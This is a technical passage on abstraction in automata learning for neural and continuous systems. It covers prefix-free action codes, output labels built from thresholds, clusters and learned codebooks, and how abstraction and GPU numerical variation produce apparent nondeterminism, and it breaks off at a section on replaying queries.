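A symbol can also stand for a sequence of different actions. Researchers who study protocols and devices have used such symbols for years. In *Action Codes*, Vaandrager and Wißmann (2023) mention a study of smartcard readers for internet banking by Chalupar and colleagues, where one input symbol stood for a USB command, a four-digit PIN and a press of the OK button. This sped up learning and made the learned model smaller. Vaandrager and Wißmann set out to determine exactly what we can infer about the original system from such a model.

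Their central definition borrows from coding theory. Let A be the set of concrete actions and B the set of abstract ones. For Mealy machines, each element of either set is a pair of an input and an output. An action code is a partial map f from B to the non-empty finite sequences over A such that

if f(b) is a prefix of f(b′), then b = b′.

Because of this condition, one can read a run from left to right and know when each abstract action is complete. In the octal ASCII code, for example, *a* is 141 and *b* is 142. Both start with 1 and 4, so the third digit determines which letter it is. Older theories of action refinement replace *a* and *b* by separate sequences from the start. The system then has to choose between them at the first digit, which makes a deterministic system nondeterministic.

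The ten-state driving machine above has two inputs, slow and fast. We can define *crawl* as slow, slow and *dash* as fast, fast, and have each abstract output list both output labels. The pair (dash, far-near) stands for the sequence (fast, far), (fast, near). All the sequences are distinct and have length two, so none is a prefix of another.

The prefix condition rules out some alphabets that an engineer might want. The engineer can't add a symbol for a single fast step, because (fast, far) is a prefix of the sequence (fast, far), (fast, near). An alphabet whose symbols hold the same action for one, two or four steps therefore falls outside the theory, unless the duration becomes part of the concrete action. The engineer also can't reduce the outputs to the worst label, because each abstract pair stands for at most one concrete sequence. Near-near and far-near would both become near, so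 (dash, near) would stand for two concrete sequences.

An action code can't map several values to one symbol, so it doesn't replace the mapper of Aarts and colleagues. Vaandrager and Wißmann call the two theories orthogonal and recommend combining them. In the vehicle, the mapper turns numbers into slow, fast and the three labels, and the action code combines sequences of these symbols into longer steps.

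The component that carries out the code, which they call an adaptor, works as follows:

1. It receives an abstract input from the learner and starts at the root of a tree that contains all the sequences in the code.
2. It sends the concrete input that leads towards the requested symbol, reads the output, and follows the branch for that input and output.
3. It repeats this until it reaches a leaf, and then returns the abstract output written there.

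For this to work, the system must accept every input at any time, and the tree must have a branch for every possible output. Whatever the system outputs, the adaptor must be able to reach a leaf for the requested symbol, and it must have only one suitable input at each point. Under these conditions, a deterministic system still looks deterministic to the learner.

The actions that an input symbol stands for may depend on earlier outputs. For example, a symbol could mean "go fast, then go slow if the output was near, or fast again if it was far". Vaandrager and Wißmann knew of no case study that used such adaptive codes. These codes seem well suited to a robot, which may need different movements to carry out the same command.

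### Contraction, refinement and concretization

Three operators connect the concrete and the abstract machines. Contraction, written α, follows a concrete machine M in longer steps. It starts in the same initial state and adds an abstract transition wherever M can complete a whole sequence of the code. For crawl and dash, the contraction of the ten-state machine has six states:

| Distance | crawl | dash |
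|---|---|---|
| 10 | far-far, to 8 | far-near, to 4 |
| 8 | far-far, to 6 | near-near, to 2 |
| 6 | near-near, to 4 | near-hit |
| 4 | near-near, to 2 | near-hit |
| 2 | near-hit | hit-hit |
| after a hit | hit-hit | hit-hit |

The odd distances are gone because the vehicle only passes through them in the middle of a symbol.

Refinement, written ρ, translates an abstract machine N back into concrete actions. It replaces each transition with the sequence the code specifies and adds nothing else. Sequences that begin alike share their first steps, which solves the problem with 141 and 142.

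Concretization, written γ, also puts the sequences back, but it adds a "chaos" state for inputs that don't fit the code. Once a run enters this state, anything can happen. After slow, fast, for example, the code no longer says anything, so the concretization allows every possible continuation, even a vehicle that is far away again after a hit. (It also leaves the first label open while a symbol is unfinished.)

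To compare machines, write M ⊑ N if N can match every step that M can take, starting from their initial states. Vaandrager and Wißmann prove two equivalences, which mathematicians call Galois connections:

**ρ(N) ⊑ M if and only if N ⊑ α(M)**

**α(M) ⊑ N if and only if M ⊑ γ(N)**

In the first one, the direction from left to right assumes that N uses only actions that the code defines, and the other direction that M is deterministic. The second assumes that the code covers the outputs of M. If the learner finds a machine N equivalent to the contraction, both apply, and the concrete system lies between two bounds:

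ρ(N) ⊑ M ⊑ γ(N)

The lower bound means that any collision in the six-state machine also happens in the machine with steps 1 and 3. If crawl, crawl, dash ends in a hit, then so does slow, slow, slow, slow, fast, fast. The upper bound supports safety proofs, but in practice only for drivers who always complete a crawl or a dash. The sequence slow, fast, fast, fast can't be divided into crawls and dashes, so the six-state machine gives no information about it. Applying either bound to the original vehicle, with its continuous actions, also requires the mapper's theorem.

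Vaandrager and Wißmann suggest learning several partial views of a large system with different codes and combining the bounds. They also describe a way of judging codes that Maarse proposed in a master's thesis. A good contraction has few states, but every state of the original machine is only a few transitions away from one of them. Crawl and dash do well by this measure, because the contraction keeps six of the ten states and each of the other four is a single slow step away from one of those six.

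### Actions with many dimensions

So far, each of the vehicle's actions has been a single number. If an action has m dimensions and the mapper allows k values in each, the grid has kᵐ input symbols. If the number of values differs between dimensions, the number of symbols is the product of those numbers. An example in the FalCAuN documentation lists two values for one signal and three for another, which gives six symbols.

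Vaandrager's rule of thumb is that learning is practical only with fewer than about 100 inputs. This allows nine values per dimension in two dimensions, three in four dimensions or two in six. The twelve joint targets of ANYmal D exceed the limit even with two values each, since 2¹² is 4,096. The bound on queries grows only in proportion to the number of symbols, but that number grows exponentially with the dimension, reaching kᵐ for k values in each of m dimensions. Allowing every sequence of h grid actions as a symbol would raise it to kᵐʰ. Holding one action for h steps keeps it at kᵐ, so a longer holding time covers more simulated time without adding symbols.

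One could instead keep all joints at a neutral setting and change one at a time. With three settings for each of twelve joints, this requires 25 symbols instead of 531,441, but no symbol moves two joints at once, and a robot that can move only one joint per step is unlikely to walk. It is probably better to take a few dozen complete action vectors, or short sequences of them, from recordings of the robot's own controller, so that the joints move together in ways the controller uses. However, these vectors are isolated points, and there is no rule for deciding which other actions each one represents.

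Some neural world models learn a small set of discrete actions. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024), for example, learned eight from videos of games. These are often called latent actions or action codes, though they are unrelated to the prefix-free codes above. Each one corresponds to a fixed vector inside the network, so they could serve as an input alphabet without a grid, but no published work seems to have used them this way in automata learning. Their meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer, so someone would first have to find out what each one does and whether it does the same thing in every situation. A proof about the resulting automaton would also be about the learned actions, so applying it to a physical robot would require a reliable translation from these actions to motor commands.

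## Turning continuous observations into output labels

Output labels are easier to define than input symbols in one respect, because nobody has to choose a representative observation for each label. The mapper translates observations into labels but never has to translate labels back. The number of labels also doesn't appear in the bound on the number of queries. Extra labels require more queries only if they separate states that would otherwise behave alike.

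Using more output labels can even reduce the number of counterexamples the learner needs. Suppose *slow* moves the vehicle 1 m, *fast* moves it 2 m, and the mapper returns the distance rounded to the nearest metre, or *hit* if the distance is 0 or less. The machine still has ten states, but the first two columns of the L* table distinguish all of them. For example, *slow* and *fast* give 6 and 5 from 7 m, but 5 and 4 from 6 m. The learner therefore finds the whole machine without a counterexample, whereas its first hypothesis had only one state when the labels were *far*, *near* and *hit*.

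This doesn't carry over to ANYmal D, whose observations contain 45 numbers. Even one threshold per number would allow 2⁴⁵ labels, about 35 trillion, so nearly every moment of a walk could get its own label. To decide which differences matter, a person can write thresholds, an algorithm can cluster recorded observations, or a neural encoder can produce codes.

### Thresholds written by hand

An engineer can write labels by hand only if they know what the numbers in the observation mean and which values matter. Each label is a named interval, such as *near*, that anyone who knows the units can understand. FalCAuN takes its thresholds from the requirements under test, so its labels capture exactly the distinctions the requirements need. For ANYmal D, an engineer could define *upright*, *tilted* and *fallen* from the three numbers that give the direction of gravity and ignore the other 42 numbers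 in the observation.

Which quantity is used as the output can matter more than where it is divided into labels. In *Automata Learning for Automated Test Generation of Real Time Localization Systems*, Plambeck, Schyga and colleagues (2021) studied a laser sensor that works out its own position indoors. They pushed it on a trolley around an area of 80 m² and compared its estimates with those of a motion capture system. From many possible outputs, such as errors along each axis or errors in orientation, they chose the straight-line position error and divided it into *non-critical* and *critical*. For the input, they divided the sensor's orientation into four sectors, because the error seemed to depend on which side of the hall the sensor faced. Merging successive identical input-output pairs reduced about 10,000 data points to fewer than 100, and the first automaton had three states.

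The automaton reproduced all three validation recordings with four sectors, two with six, and one with eight. This is only a small test, but Plambeck and colleagues' explanation that larger models need more samples is plausible. The same should hold for finer output labels whenever the learner works from a fixed set of recordings.

The thresholds can also come from data. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) learned automata from recurrent neural networks that output a probability. He divided the range from 0 to 1 into intervals that each contained equally many outputs, used the interval as the label, and took its mean as the automaton's estimate of the probability. These intervals are still readable, but their ends depend on the sample. If a requirement mentions 0.1 and the nearest cut falls at 0.08, the label for an output between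 those values doesn't show whether the output is above or below 0.1.

### Clusters found in recorded observations

A clustering algorithm assigns a group number to each recorded observation. A person has to look at a group's members to find out what its number means. The common k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every observation to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the mean of its members. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

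Suppose recordings of the vehicle contain each whole distance from 1 to 9 m equally often. With k = 3, the best centres are at 2, 5 and 8 m, and the boundaries are at 3.5 and 6.5 m. Neither boundary matches the threshold at 5 m. Worse, no recording contains a collision, so a later observation of −1 m gets the same label as 2 m, the nearest centre. The algorithm groups observations by numerical closeness, regardless of which values mean a collision.

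*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a method that uses such clusters but adds a few labels with a fixed meaning. CASTLE learns a model of an environment with real-valued observations, a few discrete actions and random behaviour. The environments were standard control tasks from OpenAI Gym, which are ordinary physics programs rather than neural simulators, though neural agents produced the recordings.

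CASTLE starts from 2,500 recorded episodes per task. If the observations have many dimensions, it first reduces them, on the assumption that little is lost if the agent's action can still be predicted from what remains. Linear discriminant analysis does this automatically by finding directions along which observations that led to different actions are far apart. Alternatively, a person proposes a few features and trains small decision trees to predict the action from them. The features are good enough if these trees do about as well as trees trained on the full observations. According to Muškardin, finding the features took a few hours of trying arithmetic combinations of the original numbers.

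After rescaling the reduced observations, CASTLE runs k-means and replaces each observation with its cluster number. It then adds three labels:

- *init* replaces the cluster number of the first observation in an episode. Episodes start at random positions, and this gives them all one common initial state.
- *goal* marks an observation at which the agent has completed the task.
- *bad* marks a failure, which can be a crash or the end of the permitted time.

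In the Mountain Car task, an agent must rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill, and the episode fails after 200 steps. The same position and speed can therefore be labelled *bad* at step 200 but get an ordinary cluster label at step 50. In Aarts and colleagues' terms, the mapper that assigns these labels needs a state that counts steps.

IOALERGIA, an algorithm that learns from recordings without making queries, takes the labelled episodes as input. It arranges them in a tree, where episodes that begin the same way share a path, and then merges nodes whose futures don't differ significantly in a statistical test. The result is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. One cluster can appear as several states if what came before it affects what follows. With 16 clusters for Mountain Car, the models usually had between 28 and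 52 states.

CASTLE then improves the model by acting on it. A model checker computes the policy with the highest probability of reaching *goal*, and the policy controls the real environment for 50 episodes. Since the model is imperfect, the environment sometimes moves to a cluster that the model didn't predict. CASTLE therefore keeps up to four candidate states, gives more weight to those whose cluster centres lie close to the actual observation, and draws the next action according to the weights. It labels the new episodes, adds them to the old ones and learns the model again. Tappler and colleagues repeated this 25 times, or 15 times for Cartpole, and report these averages over five experiments:

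| Task | Numbers per observation | Reduction | Clusters | States | Reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | hand-made | 256 | 472 | −113 | 42% |
| Acrobot | 6 | automatic | 256 | 482 | −156 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | hand-made | 512 | 1,122 | 213 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | automatic | 512 | 1,100 | 103 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | 2 | none | 256 | 363 | −136 | 42% |
| Cartpole | 4 | none | 128 | 213 | 195 | 88% |

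In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum up to a given height, and the table counts only runs that took at most 100 steps. With a limit of 130 steps, the figures rise to 82% and 35%. The 42% for Mountain Car probably also refers to a strict target, because Tappler and colleagues write that their policies complete the task easily. For Lunar Lander, Muškardin's thesis reports the same results but with 1,024 clusters. It also mentions a cluster numbered 970, so 1,024 may be the right number.

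The models are small, whereas without clusters a learner would have started from between 210,000 and 560,000 different observations, because no observation occurred twice in the recordings. The models are also good enough for control. With the hand-made reduction, the Lunar Lander policy got more reward than two of the three neural agents used for comparison.

Linear discriminant analysis can never return more directions than the number of actions minus one, which may explain part of the large gap between the two reductions. Lunar Lander has four actions, so its eight original numbers are reduced to at most three, and Acrobot has three actions, so its six are reduced to at most two. A reduction guided by the agent's actions also removes whatever the agent ignores, which is a problem for safety. If a robot's controller ignores the temperature of its motors, the temperature will probably disappear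 before clustering, and no label can then show that a motor is overheating.

More clusters led to better policies. On Mountain Car, 256 clusters did better than 128 or 64, and on Cartpole, 128 did better than 64 or 32. A policy chooses one action per state, so if a cluster includes both moments when the right action is to push left and moments when it is to push right, and the history doesn't separate them, some get the wrong action. Smaller clusters mix fewer such moments. But using more clusters also slowed the computation, mainly the automaton learning, and left fewer recorded observations in each cluster. Lunar Lander had about 1,100 per cluster with 512 clusters and would have half as many with 1,024. A standard rule for choosing the number of clusters gave about 128, and Tappler and colleagues used more for tasks with more dimensions.

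Tappler and colleagues designed CASTLE to achieve good control rather than to provide a proof. They tested whether a policy that succeeds in the model also succeeds in the environment. They did not show that the model contains everything the environment can do, which the mapper's theorem would require.

Muškardin later used the clusters to test agents. He picked ten important clusters per task, steered the environment into each one with a policy from CASTLE, and handed control to one of two neural agents. In Lunar Lander, the two agents had nearly equal average rewards, 280 and 283, but their failure rates differed significantly when they started from eight of the ten clusters. Clusters seem better suited to testing than to proving safety, since a tester only needs them to lead to interesting situations.

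### Clusters of robot camera images and movements

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents ENAP, a method that learns a robot controller from demonstrations. These contain camera images, the robot's joint or hand positions, and its actions. ENAP clusters the observations into symbols and builds the automaton with an extended version of L*. Because the automaton is a controller, the observation symbols are its inputs and the actions are its outputs. A simulator has actions as inputs and observations as outputs, but the step from continuous observations to symbols is the same.

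A neural encoder first turns each observation into a feature vector. The vectors are then clustered with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters, but it leaves points in sparse regions unassigned, whereas a mapper must give every observation a symbol. For some of their analyses, Pan and colleagues assigned the leftover points to the nearest cluster or ran k-means with the number of clusters HDBSCAN had found.

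Because the extended L* has no system to query, it answers a membership query by looking up all demonstrated moments with a similar history and collecting the actions and histories that followed. For an equivalence query, it checks whether the automaton has at least one matching path for each test demonstration, with actions close enough to the demonstrated ones. If no path remains for a demonstration, the beginning of that demonstration becomes a counterexample. Each transition of the finished automaton stores the average of the demonstrated actions, and a second network adds a correction to it before the robot moves. The method then retrains the encoder together with this network and repeats the clustering.

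Pan and colleagues used about 400 demonstrations for each simulated task and about 25 for each task on a real robot arm. The table compares ENAP's success rates with the best of the other methods they tested:

| Task | ENAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Insert a peg, simulated | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Five subtasks in a fixed order, simulated | 96.8% | 90.6% |
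| Five interdependent subtasks, simulated | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| Stack Lego bricks, real | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Sort cans into bowls, real | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Move a clothes hanger, real | 94.1% | 64.7% |

On the real robot, ENAP was compared only with π0.5, a large model that turns images and instructions into actions. π0.5 has 3.4 billion parameters, and ENAP has 23 million. The real-robot percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so there were probably 17 trials per task, and a difference of three successes in the can-sorting task is not strong evidence.

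The results depend heavily on the encoder. When Pan and colleagues took it from a policy trained to be reliable at the task, the success rate rose to 98.8% for the cubes and 85.6% for the peg, roughly matching that policy's own. Different encoders also produced different automata for the same peg task. A GPT model named the phases, such as "Hold", from representatives of each cluster, so a reader of the automaton relies on a second model's interpretation.

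Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the structure is sensitive to the method's settings, and they leave open whether it transfers between tasks and robots. Verification is also difficult because a lookup can't answer a query about a situation nobody demonstrated, and because the correcting network can change every action, so the automaton alone doesn't determine what the robot does.

### Codes produced by a neural encoder

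Some neural networks already turn observations into discrete codes. One common method compares the encoder's output vector with a learned list of vectors, called the codebook, and returns the index of the nearest entry. Another, finite scalar quantization, rounds each coordinate to one of a few levels. Both methods turn an image or a vector into one or more whole numbers without a separate clustering step, but people can't read meaning directly from those numbers.

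Labels from a learned codebook can be hard to interpret. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached an eight-entry codebook to the video model V-JEPA 2, without changing the model's weights, and compared the codes for pairs of human actions. The codes differed significantly between actions, but carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about them, out of a possible 3 bits. Different actions mostly shared the same codes and differed only in how often each code occurred. Liu stresses that a symbol has no intrinsic meaning, and that researchers have to establish its meaning by checking which physical conditions produce it.

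Eight codes would make a manageable alphabet, but world models usually need far more because they have to predict or reconstruct the whole scene. The tokenizer in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) divides each frame into L patches and replaces each patch with one of K codebook entries, which allows Kᴸ different labels. With only 16 patches and 64 entries, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible labels. The state in *MemoWM* (2026) has 1,024 discrete coordinates. If each had just two possible values, there would be about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ possible states. Most of these combinations never occur, but if almost every step produced a new one, the labels would have the same problem as raw real numbers.

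No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a world model's codes as the output alphabet of an automata learner. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) uses its codes for prediction and for choosing actions. *LATMOS* (2025) learns an automaton from sequences of observations without a given alphabet, but the automaton describes when a task is complete, not how a simulator behaves.

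The closest work is probably *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026), which learns to plan rearrangements of objects from images. An encoder with finite scalar quantization turns each image into a code, and a second network learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action. A third network learns to recover the action from the two codes, which discourages the encoder from discarding what the action changed. *STRIPS-WM* then treats each distinct code as a node in a graph and each recorded action as an arrow.

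In two simulated domains, this gave exactly the right number of nodes, 16 and 101. With photographs of a real table, it gave 111 nodes for 71 actual arrangements, so some arrangements had received more than one code. A constraint solver fixed this by assigning each node a list of true-or-false facts and finding simple rules for how each action changes them. The 111 nodes ended up with only 71 distinct lists. Planning with these rules succeeded in every test, while searching the original graph succeeded in 93.5%. An automata learner would similarly merge histories that no suffix distinguishes, but it can't merge two codes that appear as different output labels, because it treats different labels as different behaviour. Someone would have to merge such codes before learning.

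One can also train an encoder so that the discrete model comes with a guarantee. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez did this in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) and *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). Their method runs a trained agent in a continuous environment, learns a discrete model, and bounds how far the model can differ from the environment. If the bound is small, the probability of reaching a given set of states is similar in both, which makes model checking worthwhile. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) divides a continuous latent space into finitely many regions. In one example, the latent space has two dimensions and the original system has six. After verification, the method translates the safe regions back into the original states, so an engineer can read the result without interpreting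 any codes. Neither approach learns an automaton from queries, but both show that learned labels can have a stated relation to the system.

### Labels read from images

When a simulator returns camera images, as BWM does, an engineer can't directly define a label as "distance at most 5". The usual solution is a classifier, a network trained on examples to label each image *far*, *near* or *hit*. The labels have readable names again, but the classifier's errors carry over into the automaton.

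Ajith and Chamzas trained a classifier to recognise their learned facts in new images of a simulated table. It classified every undisturbed image correctly, and 99.7% of images when they shifted the camera and added other errors. An error rate of 0.3% still matters in automata learning, which can take hundreds of queries. With 408 queries, the bound for the two-symbol vehicle, about one answer would be wrong. In L*, a single wrong entry can make two rows differ that should be equal, and so create a state that doesn't exist.

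If the simulator and the classifier are both deterministic, repeating a query won't correct a wrong label, because the same image gets the same label every time. The learner then builds a correct model of the simulator and the classifier together, including the classifier's errors. An engineer can check a falsely reported hit by replaying the run and looking at the image, but if the classifier misses a real hit, there may be no suspicious run to replay.

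Errors are also more likely in unusual situations, which are often the most important ones in a safety analysis. Ajith and Chamzas's classifier became unreliable when the robot dropped an object between two permitted positions, which was not one of the 101 states it had learned. An extra label such as *unknown* for images classified with low confidence would at least flag these situations, though networks can also assign wrong labels with high confidence.

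*DeepDFA* (2026) handles uncertainty by having its classifier pass the automaton a probability for each possible symbol, rather than a single symbol. But the automaton is known in advance and helps to train the classifier, so this doesn't solve the problem for a learner that still has to find the automaton.

Sometimes no classifier could assign the right label, because the image lacks the information needed. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot whose ordinary colour camera can't measure the temperature of a pan. A world model trained on its images may not represent the temperature at all. In another example, a spill is easy to see once it happens, but the model can't predict it reliably without knowing whether the bottle is full. The automaton's transitions into *spill* would then be inaccurate even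 though the label itself was accurate.

### Output labels and clusters of hidden states

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Researchers often cluster these vectors too, but the clusters are candidates for the automaton's states rather than output labels. This is because the hidden state summarises what has happened so far, while an output label describes what the system returned at one moment.

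The vehicle example shows why output labels shouldn't be confused with states. The last label is "far" at both 10 m and 7 m, but after one fast step of 2 m, the vehicle that started at 10 m is still "far" and the one that started at 7 m is "near". Using labels as states would merge the two distances. The state of DreamerV3, a well-known world model, is similarly divided into discrete codes and a continuous recurrent vector, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes. Two moments with the same codes can therefore develop differently, because their recurrent vectors may differ. The codes could still serve as output labels, and the learner would find the missing distinctions through its suffixes.

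ENAP uses both kinds of cluster. HDBSCAN groups observations into symbols, while a recurrent network with 64 hidden units summarises the history of symbols and actions as a vector. Histories share a state of the automaton if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above a threshold. This threshold must be chosen carefully, because in a fully saturated network, where every unit is at −1 or +1, two vectors that differ in one of 64 units still have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Pan and colleagues got the best results with an intermediate threshold. When they left out the part of the training that pushes different phases apart, the automaton broke into fragments with many spurious transitions.

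Muškardin tested whether clusters of a recurrent network's hidden states match the true states of an automaton. He trained networks on languages whose correct automaton he knew, then clustered their hidden states. Even with a clustering method that gave a reasonable number of clusters, the match was perfect in only 58% of cases. For more complex languages, which require a stack as memory, the clusters didn't correspond to the true states, and he advises against relying on clusters alone.

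He had more success treating the network as a black box and learning from its outputs, an approach that won first place in TAYSIR, a competition on extracting models from trained networks. For a neural simulator, this suggests focusing on the output labels and letting the learner infer the states. This approach also doesn't require access to the network's hidden vectors.

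## How an abstraction makes a deterministic system look nondeterministic

A learner can infer a system's states only if the same input sequence always gets the same answer. The vehicle meets this condition when the inputs are numbers: from 10 m, two actions of 2 m always end at 6 m. With symbols it may not. Suppose the mapper can send any action above 1.5 for *fast*, and the learner sends *fast, fast* twice:

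| Actions sent | Distances | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 8, 6 | far, far |
| 3, 3 | 7, 4 | far, near |

The vehicle followed the same equation both times, but the learner receives only the labels, so it gets two different outputs for the same query. This apparent nondeterminism comes from the abstraction, not the system.

### Why L* fails on such answers

In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) call it a conflict when two runs begin with the same inputs but have different outputs for them. No deterministic Mealy machine can produce both runs.

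An entry in the L* table can't hold both outputs either. In the first table for the vehicle, the entry in row *fast* and column *fast* is the last output of *fast, fast*. If the mapper sent 2 and 2, that entry is far, and the first hypothesis has one state that always outputs far. Suppose a test then sends 3 and 3 and the last output is near. Rivest and Schapire's method replaces the first *fast* with the empty prefix, gets far, and returns *fast* as a suffix that separates the states reached by the empty prefix and by *fast*. But *fast* is already a column, and the rows for those two prefixes have the same entry there. The counterexample therefore adds nothing to the table, and the learner would build the same hypothesis again.

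Ferreira and colleagues point out that when a new answer conflicts with an old one, learners have to rebuild their whole data structure, because they based earlier decisions on the old answer. The usual workaround is to repeat every query several times and take the majority answer. Their method keeps the observations in a tree outside the learner and restarts the learner from that tree, which avoids most of the repeated queries. In experiments with artificial noise, it learned the correct model in 95.5% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the usual approach.

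Both methods make sense when one of the answers is an error, such as a garbled message, but in the vehicle example both answers are correct. If the mapper draws the value for *fast* uniformly from its cell, the output is *near* in two out of nine runs, so with 11 repetitions the majority answer is *far* about 98% of the time. The vote would then remove *near* from the model, although it is a real behaviour and the more dangerous of the two.

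### Fixed representatives rule out conflicts

Coarse output labels, such as "far" for both 6 m and 10 m, can't cause a conflict if every symbol has one fixed representative, the system is deterministic, and every reset restores the same state. The symbol sequence then determines the labels.

To prove this, let out(q, i) be the output of the system in state q for action i, and next(q, i) its next state. Let rep(r, x) be the action that the mapper sends for symbol x in mapper state r. The proof is by induction on the number of symbols:

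- After a reset, the system and the mapper are in the states (q₀, r₀).
- Suppose that a given sequence of n symbols always leads to the same pair (q, r). For the next symbol x, the mapper sends i = rep(r, x) and moves to r′ = δ(r, i). The system returns o = out(q, i), and the learner receives abstr(r′, o). The new pair is (next(q, i), δ(r′, o)). Every step applies a function to values that are the same each time, so the label and the new pair are the same each time too.
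- If no action has the symbol x in state r, the answer is ⊥ and the pair stays as it was.

The proof requires abstr to give each output one label in each mapper state, but any number of outputs can share a label. The proof also covers representatives that depend on the history, such as v + 1 for the symbol *faster*. Waga uses the same property when defining a black-box system as a function from input sequences to output sequences. That definition is correct for a deterministic car model with fixed pedal positions.

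However, the result doesn't guarantee a finite machine. If the vehicle could advance by 1 m and reverse by √2 m, it would never return to exactly the same distance, and the learner would need infinitely many states.

Using one fixed action to represent each cell also hides the variation inside the cell without removing it, because a controller can still send the other actions in that cell. The absence of conflicts is therefore not evidence that the cells are well chosen.

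Aarts and colleagues saw this in the internet-call protocol SIP. During learning, their tool Tomte gave every parameter a new value, so no conflict could appear. During testing, it drew values at random from a small set, so some values repeated. One abstract sequence of four messages had always ended in the error code 481. In a test where a later message reused a number from the first one, the same abstract sequence ended in 200, which means success.

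### Logged runs and labels used as states

The argument doesn't apply to learning from logged runs, because nobody chose a representative when the data were recorded. Suppose a driver sends 2 and 2.1 in one run and 2.6 and 2.7 in another. The abstraction maps both runs to *fast, fast*, but the first ends at 5.9 m and the second at 4.7 m, so the log contains a conflict even though the vehicle is deterministic.

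The recorded frequency of each answer depends partly on how the driver chooses actions. A driver who picks fast actions uniformly at random gets "near" at the second step in 22% of runs, while a cautious driver who never exceeds 2.4 m never gets it. A model that treats the 22% as a property of the vehicle would mispredict outcomes for the cautious driver.

Even with fixed representatives, a model that uses the current label as its whole state can look nondeterministic. It merges distances that L* keeps apart, such as 10 m and 7 m, so one symbol can have two outcomes. The graph in STRIPS-WM is such a model.

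Finer output labels help in this case because each label covers fewer distances. But they make conflicts more likely when the actions vary within a cell. If the mapper reported the distance to the nearest metre, the actions 2 and 2.6 would already give different outputs, 8 and 7, after one step.

### Real nondeterminism in neural systems

A neural system can also produce different outputs for the same concrete actions. The most obvious reason is that many networks sample, as the ANYmal D simulation does. The video simulator in *Action Forcing* (Sundar, Hou and colleagues, 2026), trained on footage from small delivery-style rovers, starts each new chunk of video from random noise. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot software, treats a sampling network as a deterministic function of its input and a stream of random numbers. Recording that stream and supplying it again removes the variation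 caused by sampling.

Random starting states can produce the same conflict as the abstraction. With *fast* fixed at 2, a vehicle that starts at 10 m outputs *far, far* for the input *fast, fast*, and one that starts at 9 m outputs *far, near*. An incomplete reset has a similar effect. If a recurrent network keeps its hidden vector from the previous query, its output depends on earlier queries.

Numerical variation is harder to control. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order under different conditions. Sundar and colleagues ran their simulator with the same weights and seeds on different GPU hardware. In the first chunk of video, the mean pixel values of the frames differed by 0.43 on average. By the eighth chunk, the difference had grown to 13.08, because the simulator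 builds each chunk on the previous ones.

Running on a single machine seems to make results much more repeatable. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran neural robot controllers in conventional simulators and compared the recordings bit by bit. Reruns on the same computer were identical, but when they changed the processor or the GPU, the runs diverged in seven of eight comparisons. In one task, a different processor changed the simulator's internal state at the first step, but the difference took 54 steps to reach the camera images and 58 to reach the actions, so a short query could easily miss it.

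Even on one GPU, results can depend on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes together. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that the same GPU program, seed and inputs give identical results, but the result for one input can change when others share its batch. With a standard GPU library, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found a difference at eleven of twelve batch sizes. Both papers are about matrix multiplication, which neural simulators also use. A learner that sends 64 queries at once and later repeats one of them alone could therefore get a slightly different observation. *DiFR* (2025) describes GPU programs that avoid this problem because their results don't depend on the batch size, so reruns on fixed hardware are identical.

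Parallel copies of a simulator can also disagree. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a ball into a stack of cubes in seven GPU physics simulators, none of them neural, with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness. Three gave different results from run to run. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill repeated their overall results, but the cubes' final positions differed by more than 4 cm on average between copies within a single run. If a learner spreads its queries over such copies, the same actions could produce different answers depending on which copy runs them.

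Most of these differences change a label only when the observation is near a threshold, as when the vehicle stops at exactly 5 m. Coarse output labels with well-placed thresholds therefore help against numerical variation, though a difference that grows thirtyfold may still cross a wide margin in a long query.

If a neural encoder supplies the labels, the mapper itself can give different labels for the same input. Jadhav (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, studied an encoder that turns the change between two video frames into codes from a list of 128. Running it on a different type of GPU changed between 2.5% and 8% of the codes, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed 74%. The same switch changed only 2% of an untrained encoder's codes, so training had apparently placed many inputs close to the boundaries between codes. An encoder that runs on mixed hardware is not a single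 function, so the proof about fixed representatives no longer holds.

None of these measurements come from automata learning, so how often such variation would disturb a learner is unknown. But it can be large enough to matter. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), an unchanged robot policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes in one run and 8 of 16 in another with the same seeds. The sample is small and the cause is unclear, but a related study found that even the first camera images differed between episodes with the same seed.

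### The replay test

To find out whether a conflict comes from the system or the abstraction, one can replay the concrete actions. This requires a record of the actions, seed, starting state, raw observations and labels of every query. When two runs with the same symbols have different labels:

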